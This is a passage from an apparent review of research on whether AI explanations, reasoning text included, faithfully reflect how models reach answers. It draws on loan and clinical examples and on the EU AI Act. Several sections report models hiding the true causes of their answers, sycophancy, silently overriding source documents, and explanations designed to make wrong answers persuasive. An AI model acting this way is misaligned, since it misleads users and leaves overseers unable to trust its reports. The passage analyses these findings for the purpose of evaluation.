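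"Decorative" is too harsh for some of these cases. Suppose the bank's model writes that debts take 45% of income, that this is above the limit of 40%, and that the bank should therefore refuse. If an analyst deletes the second step, the model can infer it from the first, and the recommendation stays the same. The deleted step may still have described the model's reason correctly, because low necessity shows only that the model did not need the step in writing, which is likely on an easy task.

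High necessity does not establish fidelity either. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, argue that reasoning text is the working state of a computation, not an account of it. They compare the model to a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. The person would write whatever helped with the next step, perhaps in a private shorthand, and would leave out most of the thinking in between. For a language model, they write this as

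S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where S_k is all the text so far, M is the model, and ⊕ adds the new token to the end.

Their example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number is a sum of products of earlier ones. After 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, the next number is

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

The program needs the earlier numbers, but the rule is not written in them. A second program could add 10 to each number it writes, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. It would still report 42. If an analyst changed the last number from 14 to 15 in the first list, or from 24 to 25 in the second, either program would report 44. Both lists would therefore pass a test of whether the answer depends on the text, although anyone who took the second list at face value would misunderstand every number in it.

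This argument shows that reasoning text can be useful without being a faithful explanation. Levy and colleagues make the stronger claim that it is not an explanation of that kind. The evidence they cite shows that reasoning text often omits causes, and that developers can train models to give correct answers after irrelevant text. But a state can also be readable. The first program's list contains correct intermediate results, and the best model in Young's test acknowledged nine out of ten hints that had changed its answer. Researchers have to measure how faithful a given model's text is.

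### Predicting related answers

An explanation can be useful without describing every step if it helps people predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with the simulatability test described earlier, using language models in place of people. One model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

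Mayne and colleagues then divide the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In the earlier example, the loan officers' accuracy rose from 70% to 85%, so the normalised gain is 0.15/0.30, or 50%. A score of 100% means that explanations make every prediction correct, and a negative score means that they mislead.

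Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. They took most of the similar cases from real datasets and allowed at most two features to differ, to avoid the unrealistic inputs that are a problem in other tests. Explanations from every model raised accuracy, averaged over five predictors, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%). Using reasoning text instead of self-explanations led to the same conclusion.

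They also gave the predictors explanations from other models that had returned the same answer. These helped less than the self-explanations, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. This counts against Sarkar's argument, repeated by Herrewijnen and colleagues, that a model cannot explain its prediction because it has no access to the process behind it. But the advantage of self-explanations may have a simpler source, since a model's answers and explanations come from the same parameters. A model that gives a lot of weight to age may also tend to write about age, without any access to what happened in a particular case.

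Some explanations made predictions worse. The explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer for 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which that principle would have ruled out.

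These results are compatible with the omissions found in hint tests. Suppose the bank's model follows a rule about debts for 98 applications in 100, and a manager's note reverses the decision on the other two. An explanation that always cites the rule would let an officer predict 98 decisions correctly, but its acknowledgement rate for the note would be zero. Hint tests examine only cases in which an unusual cause decided the answer, while the prediction test averages over ordinary cases. The prediction test is more useful to an officer who wants to know how the model usually treats debt, and hint tests are more useful to an auditor looking for improper influence.

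Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests will become less informative as models improve and stop following the hints. Their own test covers only yes-or-no questions about short lists of features, which are similar to the bank's task but very different from most uses of a language model. The best score on their test was also only just over a third of the possible gain.

### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

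A user usually sees one answer and one explanation, with no second case to check them against. Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, and recent experiments have tested how well such arguments persuade people when the answer is wrong.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, had GPT-4o argue for and against answers to 100 commonsense questions. People rated how plausible each answer was on a five-point scale. Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.47 and 0.45 points in the two question sets, but lowered the ratings of right answers by 0.26 and 0.44. The gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers therefore shrank from about 1.8 points to 1.0 in one set and from 1.9 to 1.1 in the other. The researchers suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt it. The ratings measured belief in an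 answer, not trust in an AI system, and the arguments were not presented as accounts of how a model had reached the answer.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, measured trust directly with over 200 participants. They had a language model write explanations meant to make wrong answers convincing, and varied the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. Participants reported nearly the same trust in these wrong answers as in right answers with ordinary explanations. The most effective explanations imitated experts, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. People were most vulnerable on hard tasks and in factual fields such as medicine.

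The explanations were designed to persuade, so the experiment is better evidence about deliberate manipulation than about ordinary self-explanations. The nearly equal trust also doesn't show how much the persuasion added, since people facing a hard medical question may trust a wrong answer however it is explained. Fan and colleagues found that trust slowly fell as participants repeatedly detected misleading explanations. This is some evidence that false explanations reduce trust over time, but only when people can tell that something is wrong.

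Palod and colleagues used more ordinary explanations. They gave high school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Most participants could follow the problems but not solve them. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly identified as right or wrong. The acceptance rates below follow from the accuracy and recall the researchers report for each group of 25 people.

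| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 12 points |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not support such a sharp contrast. Reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only two, and it was as effective as two-sided arguments in helping people distinguish them. The results for one-sided arguments fit the conclusion a little better. Each group judged only about 100 wrong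 answers, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

Users accepted wrong answers least often when they saw the two-sided arguments, so these arguments are worth testing on more people. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote them without any record of how DeepSeek-R1 had found its answer, so they could help users even though there is no basis for calling them faithful to DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

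### Training on human approval

Language models may write such convincing explanations partly because developers train them on human approval. People compare two responses to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give a higher score r to the one they prefer. A common formula is

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The language model then learns to write responses that get higher scores. Suppose the bank's model refused an applicant because of her postcode, and raters compare two explanations, one with the true reason and one with her debts as the reason. If 80% prefer the second, the reward model learns to score it about 1.39 points higher, since 1/(1 + exp(−1.39)) is 0.8. Training then makes the language model more likely to write similar explanations.

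Raters can check an explanation against the applicant's file, so their approval may well make explanations more accurate about her debts. But they can't see whether the debts affected the recommendation any better than the loan officer can, and under the formula, fidelity increases an explanation's reward only if it makes the explanation more appealing.

The evidence that this happens is indirect. Herrewijnen and colleagues attribute the plausibility of self-explanations partly to training for helpful, coherent answers and to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, but their opinion paper reports no measurements of its own. Young cites a study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues in which five assistants trained on human feedback shifted their answers towards ones that users had suggested. This suggests that training for approval affects answers, but a model can give a sycophantic answer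 and still explain truthfully why it gave it.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) connects alignment training, which is meant to make models helpful and safe, with reasoning that justifies or hides a departure from the task. It tested whether models stayed faithful to source documents they were given. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning texts on documents chosen to create a conflict, the model argued for overriding the source, for instance because it was misinformation. GPT-4o's most common failure was to override the source without mentioning it. Claude's stated arguments may be its actual reasons for ignoring the source, so the 65.1% figure is not clear evidence of unfaithful explanation. GPT-4o's failure is closer to an explanation that leaves out a cause of the model's answer.

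Other results suggest that the problem has sources besides approval, or that approval does not always contribute to it. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues rewarded models only for outcomes, and not for sounding convincing, the models learned to exploit hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Mayne and colleagues looked for signs that models conceal socially sensitive reasons. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to be highly misleading if the education level changed, but no more likely than usual if sex, race or age changed. If approval training had taught the models to hide the influence of race, one would expect the opposite pattern.

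Developers can also use language models as judges in place of human raters, which might make matters worse. In the experiment by Palta and colleagues, arguments for wrong answers raised the ratings that OpenAI's models gave by 0.88 and 1.03 points, about twice the effect on people. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested ten AI judges of answers about images and found that instructing them to answer the question themselves before judging increased their rejection of wrong answers by 13%. Such an instruction could stop training from rewarding wrong answers that come with good arguments. It would not help when a right answer comes with a false reason, because the judge has no more access than a human rater to what produced the answer.

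## The gaps the surveys identify

Later surveys raise the same problem of missing standards that Gilpin and colleagues described in 2018. Ali and colleagues reviewed 410 articles published from 2016 to 2022 and listed what makes an explanation acceptable as a question that was still open. Kabir, Hossain and Andersson (2025), in *A Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, say the field's main challenges include the lack of an agreed definition and of standard evaluation metrics. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, make both criticisms too and conclude that the field should be replaced rather than reformed. Other problems raised in the surveys are that few studies involve real users with something at stake, that explanations do not suit the people who receive them, and that users mistake correlations for causes.

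### Definitions

Kabir and colleagues illustrate the first complaint themselves by defining interpretability both as how consistently a person can predict a model's output and as how well a person can understand its internal reasoning. An experienced loan officer might predict nearly all of a black-box model's refusals without knowing how it computes them, so the model would be interpretable by the first definition but not the second. Sovrano and colleagues count at least five definitions of "explanation" in the literature, each from a different strand of philosophy.

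As a remedy, Kabir and colleagues propose a glossary that ties each term to a measurable property, and a public registry of shared tasks and metrics, citing the 2024 "XAI 2.0" manifesto by Longo and colleagues in support of the registry. Both are still proposals. Afroogh and colleagues provide a glossary for their own paper only. In it, they define explainable AI as a second, approximate model or a measure of variable importance, and add that if the second model were completely faithful, the first would not be a black box. By this definition, every explanation the field produces is either unfaithful or of unknown fidelity, so part of their case against the field follows from how they define it. The definition would not cover a counterfactual that the bank has confirmed by rerunning its model.

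### A single score

Since fidelity metrics often contradict one another, a standard would have to say how to combine them. Kabir and colleagues offer a formula that in outline is

E = λ_F × fidelity + λ_S × stability + λ_T × trust

Each of the three parts is an average of several measures on a common scale, and the weights λ add up to 1. They are equal by default, but a system designed around its users could give trust the highest weight. With invented scores for two explanations of the refused loan, the formula gives:

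| Explanation | Fidelity | Stability | Trust | Equal weights | Half the weight on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The postcode (true) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| The debts (false) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The false explanation scores higher both times because users' greater trust in it makes up for its lower fidelity. Besides reported trust, the trust part of the formula apparently includes changes in users' performance, calibration and detection of errors, which would penalise some misleading explanations. But a user who cannot check the reason an explanation gives may do well on all of these while believing something false about the model. A minimum fidelity score would solve this, but Löfström and colleagues found no agreed threshold.

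### Thirty-one studies with clinicians

Medicine should supply good evidence about real users, because the stakes are high and the users are experts. In *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025) searched three databases for studies in which people evaluated explanations from clinical decision support systems, software that helps clinicians with diagnosis and treatment. They kept only papers published after 2017 in leading journals and conferences, which left 31.

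The studies most often surveyed participants' opinions. They had between 3 and 116 participants, with a median of about 16, and only nine had 30 or more. If 12 of 16 clinicians like an explanation, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such clinicians who would like it runs from about 48% to 93%.

Gambetti and colleagues report that clinicians' perceptions of explanations were mostly positive in 20 studies, neutral in 11 and negative in none. These counts don't measure whether explanations helped clinicians make better decisions. In the largest study, by Chanda and colleagues, 116 clinicians diagnosed melanoma with the help of Grad-CAM heat maps. The explanations raised their confidence and trust but did not significantly improve their accuracy. The survey nevertheless counts the study as positive and lists it under "Improvements in Risk Assessments". In a study by Gombolay and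 colleagues on neurological disorders, clinicians found decision trees the easiest to understand, but higher perceived explainability went with worse performance. The survey counts this study as neutral. A review that classifies studies by clinicians' perceptions can therefore find no negative results even when performance suffers.

Ellenrieder and colleagues used a better design, because including a low-performing system let them check whether explanations made bad advice more persuasive. Radiologists worked with either a high-performing or a low-performing system, with or without explanations. Explanations helped them learn more from the high-performing system and reduced the false lessons they learned from the low-performing one.

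Afroogh and colleagues cite a larger study with a less encouraging result. Among 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, a biased AI system with explanations lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations evidently did not protect the clinicians from the bias, but that figure alone does not show that they made its effect worse, since biased advice might have lowered accuracy as much without them.

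The survey of clinical studies also shows how unreliable the field's labels are. Its abstract reports that over 80% of the studies used post-hoc, model-agnostic methods "such as SHAP and Grad-CAM". But its table labels 28 of the 31 studies (90%) post-hoc and only 20 (65%) model-agnostic, and it lists Grad-CAM as model-specific.

### Explanations for different people

Ali and colleagues recommend fitting the content of explanations to the type of user. The clinical studies give some idea of what users want. In a diabetes study by Bhattacharya and colleagues, practitioners found SHAP charts too complex and preferred simple bar charts that compared patients and suggested actions. Hur and colleagues asked 63 clinicians to judge predictions of how much blood a patient would need during chest surgery. Adding a clinical explanation to the SHAP chart significantly improved trust, satisfaction and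 acceptance.

But users may want explanations that are less faithful. Bienefeld and colleagues studied 112 clinicians and developers working with a system that predicted a complication of brain haemorrhage. The developers wanted to understand the model, while the clinicians wanted its reasons to be clinically plausible. If the model used an implausible reason, nobody could satisfy both groups without hiding it from the clinicians. It is safer to give each group the same reason in a different form. For example, the bank could give the applicant a sentence about her postcode and give an auditor a table of the model's outputs when it is rerun with different postcodes.

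To close the gap, Gambetti and colleagues propose a four-step procedure in which developers identify everyone with a stake in the system, agree with them on the problem, build prototypes, and then evaluate and revise. By their count, only 12 of the 31 research teams had consulted clinicians before building the system. They also note that the evaluations left out patients, whom the decisions affect.

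### What the EU's AI Act requires

The law also distinguishes between the people who need explanations. Sovrano and colleagues assessed how well ten model-agnostic methods support three sets of duties in the EU's AI Act. They decided which properties each provision requires and grouped them under faithfulness, robustness (whether explanations stay stable and resist manipulation) and complexity. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. They then scored every method from 1 to 5 on each property, divided the scores by 5, and averaged them within each group and across the groups.

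For Article 86, which concerns explanations to people affected by a decision, SHAP gets 5 for both kinds of faithfulness, 4 for both kinds of robustness and 3 for using few features. Its score is

(1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.80

A method is unsuitable under Article 86 if it does not explain individual decisions. Partial dependence plots are excluded because they describe a model's average behaviour.

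| Provision | Duty | Three highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | The provider documents how the system works | SHAP 0.76, RuleSHAP 0.73, partial dependence 0.70 |
| Articles 13–14 | The provider explains how to use, interpret and oversee it | SHAP 0.84, RuleSHAP 0.70, partial dependence 0.65 |
| Article 86 | The organisation using it explains a decision to the person affected | SHAP 0.80, Anchors 0.68, RuleSHAP 0.67 |

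RuleSHAP uses SHAP scores to find rules that imitate the model, and Anchors looks for a short if-then rule that covers one decision.

Anchors ranks second under Article 86 despite having the lowest possible mark for stability, which Sovrano and colleagues treat as mandatory there. Because the score is an average, the method's short rules make up for the different reasons it gives on different runs. A mark of 1 is supposed to mean that a method lacks the property, but it still earns 0.2 after division by 5. A bank that took "mandatory" literally would need a minimum mark for each property instead of an average.

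The researchers changed the legal weights by up to 0.2 in either direction, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. They did not vary the marks they had given each method. If SHAP's two marks for faithfulness fell from 5 to 3, its score under Article 86 would drop to 0.67, just below that of Anchors. This could happen, because the top marks apply to exact SHAP values and the researchers acknowledge that approximations can be less faithful. They present the scores as a guide to promising methods, not as proof of compliance. The assessment also leaves out models that are interpretable by design, so a bank cannot use it to judge whether a point score would satisfy the Act better than SHAP on a black box.

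An amending law has also moved the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026).

### Correlations presented as causes

Ali and colleagues warn that the correlations a model finds may not be causal. Afroogh and colleagues add that people can misread an explanation even when a feature has no correlation with the outcome. They call such features suppressor variables, because a model uses them to remove noise from other features.

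Suppose that lasting debt makes people more likely to default, while holiday debt, which everyone repays in January, has no relationship with default or with lasting debt. The bank records only total debt and holiday debt. A good model would compute

risk score = total debt − holiday debt

An applicant with a total debt of 5 units, of which 2 are for a holiday, gets a risk score of 3. Using someone with no debts as the baseline, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give +5 to total debt and −2 to holiday debt. If she borrows one more unit for a holiday, her risk score stays at 3, because her total debt and her holiday debt both rise by 1. But she might conclude from the −2 that borrowing for holidays makes her look safer.

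These feature scores are perfectly faithful to the model. The mistake lies in what they are taken to show about the world, yet Afroogh and colleagues cite suppressor variables as part of a faithfulness problem. They draw a similar conclusion about a language model that assigned protocols for brain scans. Deleting the words that Integrated Gradients ranked highest sharply reduced the model's performance, although experts found that these words often missed the clinically decisive concepts. Afroogh and colleagues at one point treat this as evidence that the explanations misrepresented the model, but elsewhere they concede that the fault could lie with the model, the explanation or the deletion test. The deletion result suggests that the model did rely on the wrong words, in which case the explanations revealed a fault in the model.

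Research on causal inference offers the best-developed response. It requires a causal explanation to predict what would happen if someone actively changed a feature. Afroogh and colleagues do not expect this to fix explanation methods, because causal claims need either experiments or strong assumptions about unmeasured causes, and such assumptions are hard to justify for deep networks with very many inputs. They would treat feature scores as hints about what to test. For example, the bank could test whether debt causes default by offering debt relief to randomly chosen customers and comparing their repayments with those of other customers, though this would not explain the model.

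### The dispute over the remedy

One argument for improving post-hoc methods is that organisations already use black boxes and people will keep asking questions about them. Developers, loan officers and auditors often query the same model separately and get conflicting answers. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an organisation should instead maintain one documented surrogate for as long as it uses the model. The surrogate must match the black box on every recorded output, and an algorithm revises it when a new output contradicts it. People get explanations by querying the surrogate and its records.

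This would make the bank's explanations more consistent and easier to audit. But the same outputs can arise for different reasons. Müller and colleagues acknowledge this limit and claim only to match the observations, not to describe hidden reasoning. They also assume that the model never changes, so a bank that retrains its model every month would have to start again each time.

Rudin and other supporters of intrinsic models would avoid the problem by replacing the black box. Afroogh and colleagues accept such models where they perform well enough. For loan tables, the loss of accuracy may be moderate, but nobody has an equally readable replacement for a large language model. Gombolay and colleagues' results with decision trees suggest that exact fidelity does not make a model easy to use. The clinical literature provides little evidence on intrinsic models, since only three of the 31 studies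 relied solely on intrinsic explanations, and one of those used the attention weights of a neural network.

Tim Miller, whose definition of interpretability many surveys use, proposes a different kind of support that he calls evaluative AI. The system helps a person weigh the evidence for and against the options she is considering, instead of recommending an answer and then defending it. A loan officer inclined to approve an application might see that the applicant's income supports approval and her late payments count against it. This could reduce the overreliance that explanations of a single recommendation often cause, and Palod and colleagues' small experiment with two-sided arguments gives the idea some support.

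Evaluative AI has drawbacks, however. Weighing evidence takes time, which an officer with sixty files may not have. If the model predicts defaults better than she does, withholding its recommendation could lead to worse decisions. If the evidence comes from a model, somebody also has to check its fidelity, for example whether evidence labeled "late payments" reflects late payments or the applicant's district.

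Afroogh and colleagues include evaluative AI in a broader plan to replace explanations for users with verification by experts. They compare AI to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding its mechanism, because clinical tests showed that it works. Panels of experts would test AI systems, certify their performance and keep records for audits, and other people would rely on the experts. This approach has a clear advantage for systems in which several AI agents choose their own tools, because an explanation of one model's output leaves out most of what happened.

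Afroogh and colleagues reject the compromise of having experts check post-hoc explanations, which they say would produce "expert-endorsed misinformation". The objection is fair if the experts only judge whether an explanation sounds right, but experts could also test the explanation by rerunning the model. They also argue that an incomplete explanation needs another model to explain how it relates to the black box, which needs another in turn, without end. This does not follow, because an analyst can measure where a surrogate and a black box disagree without building a third model.

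Verification works best when experts can find out whether an output was right. A bank can observe whether the people it lends to repay, but it never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. A model that refuses reliable borrowers from one district could therefore pass a test based on past loans. Even a sound certificate would not give the refused applicant the explanation that Article 86 requires.
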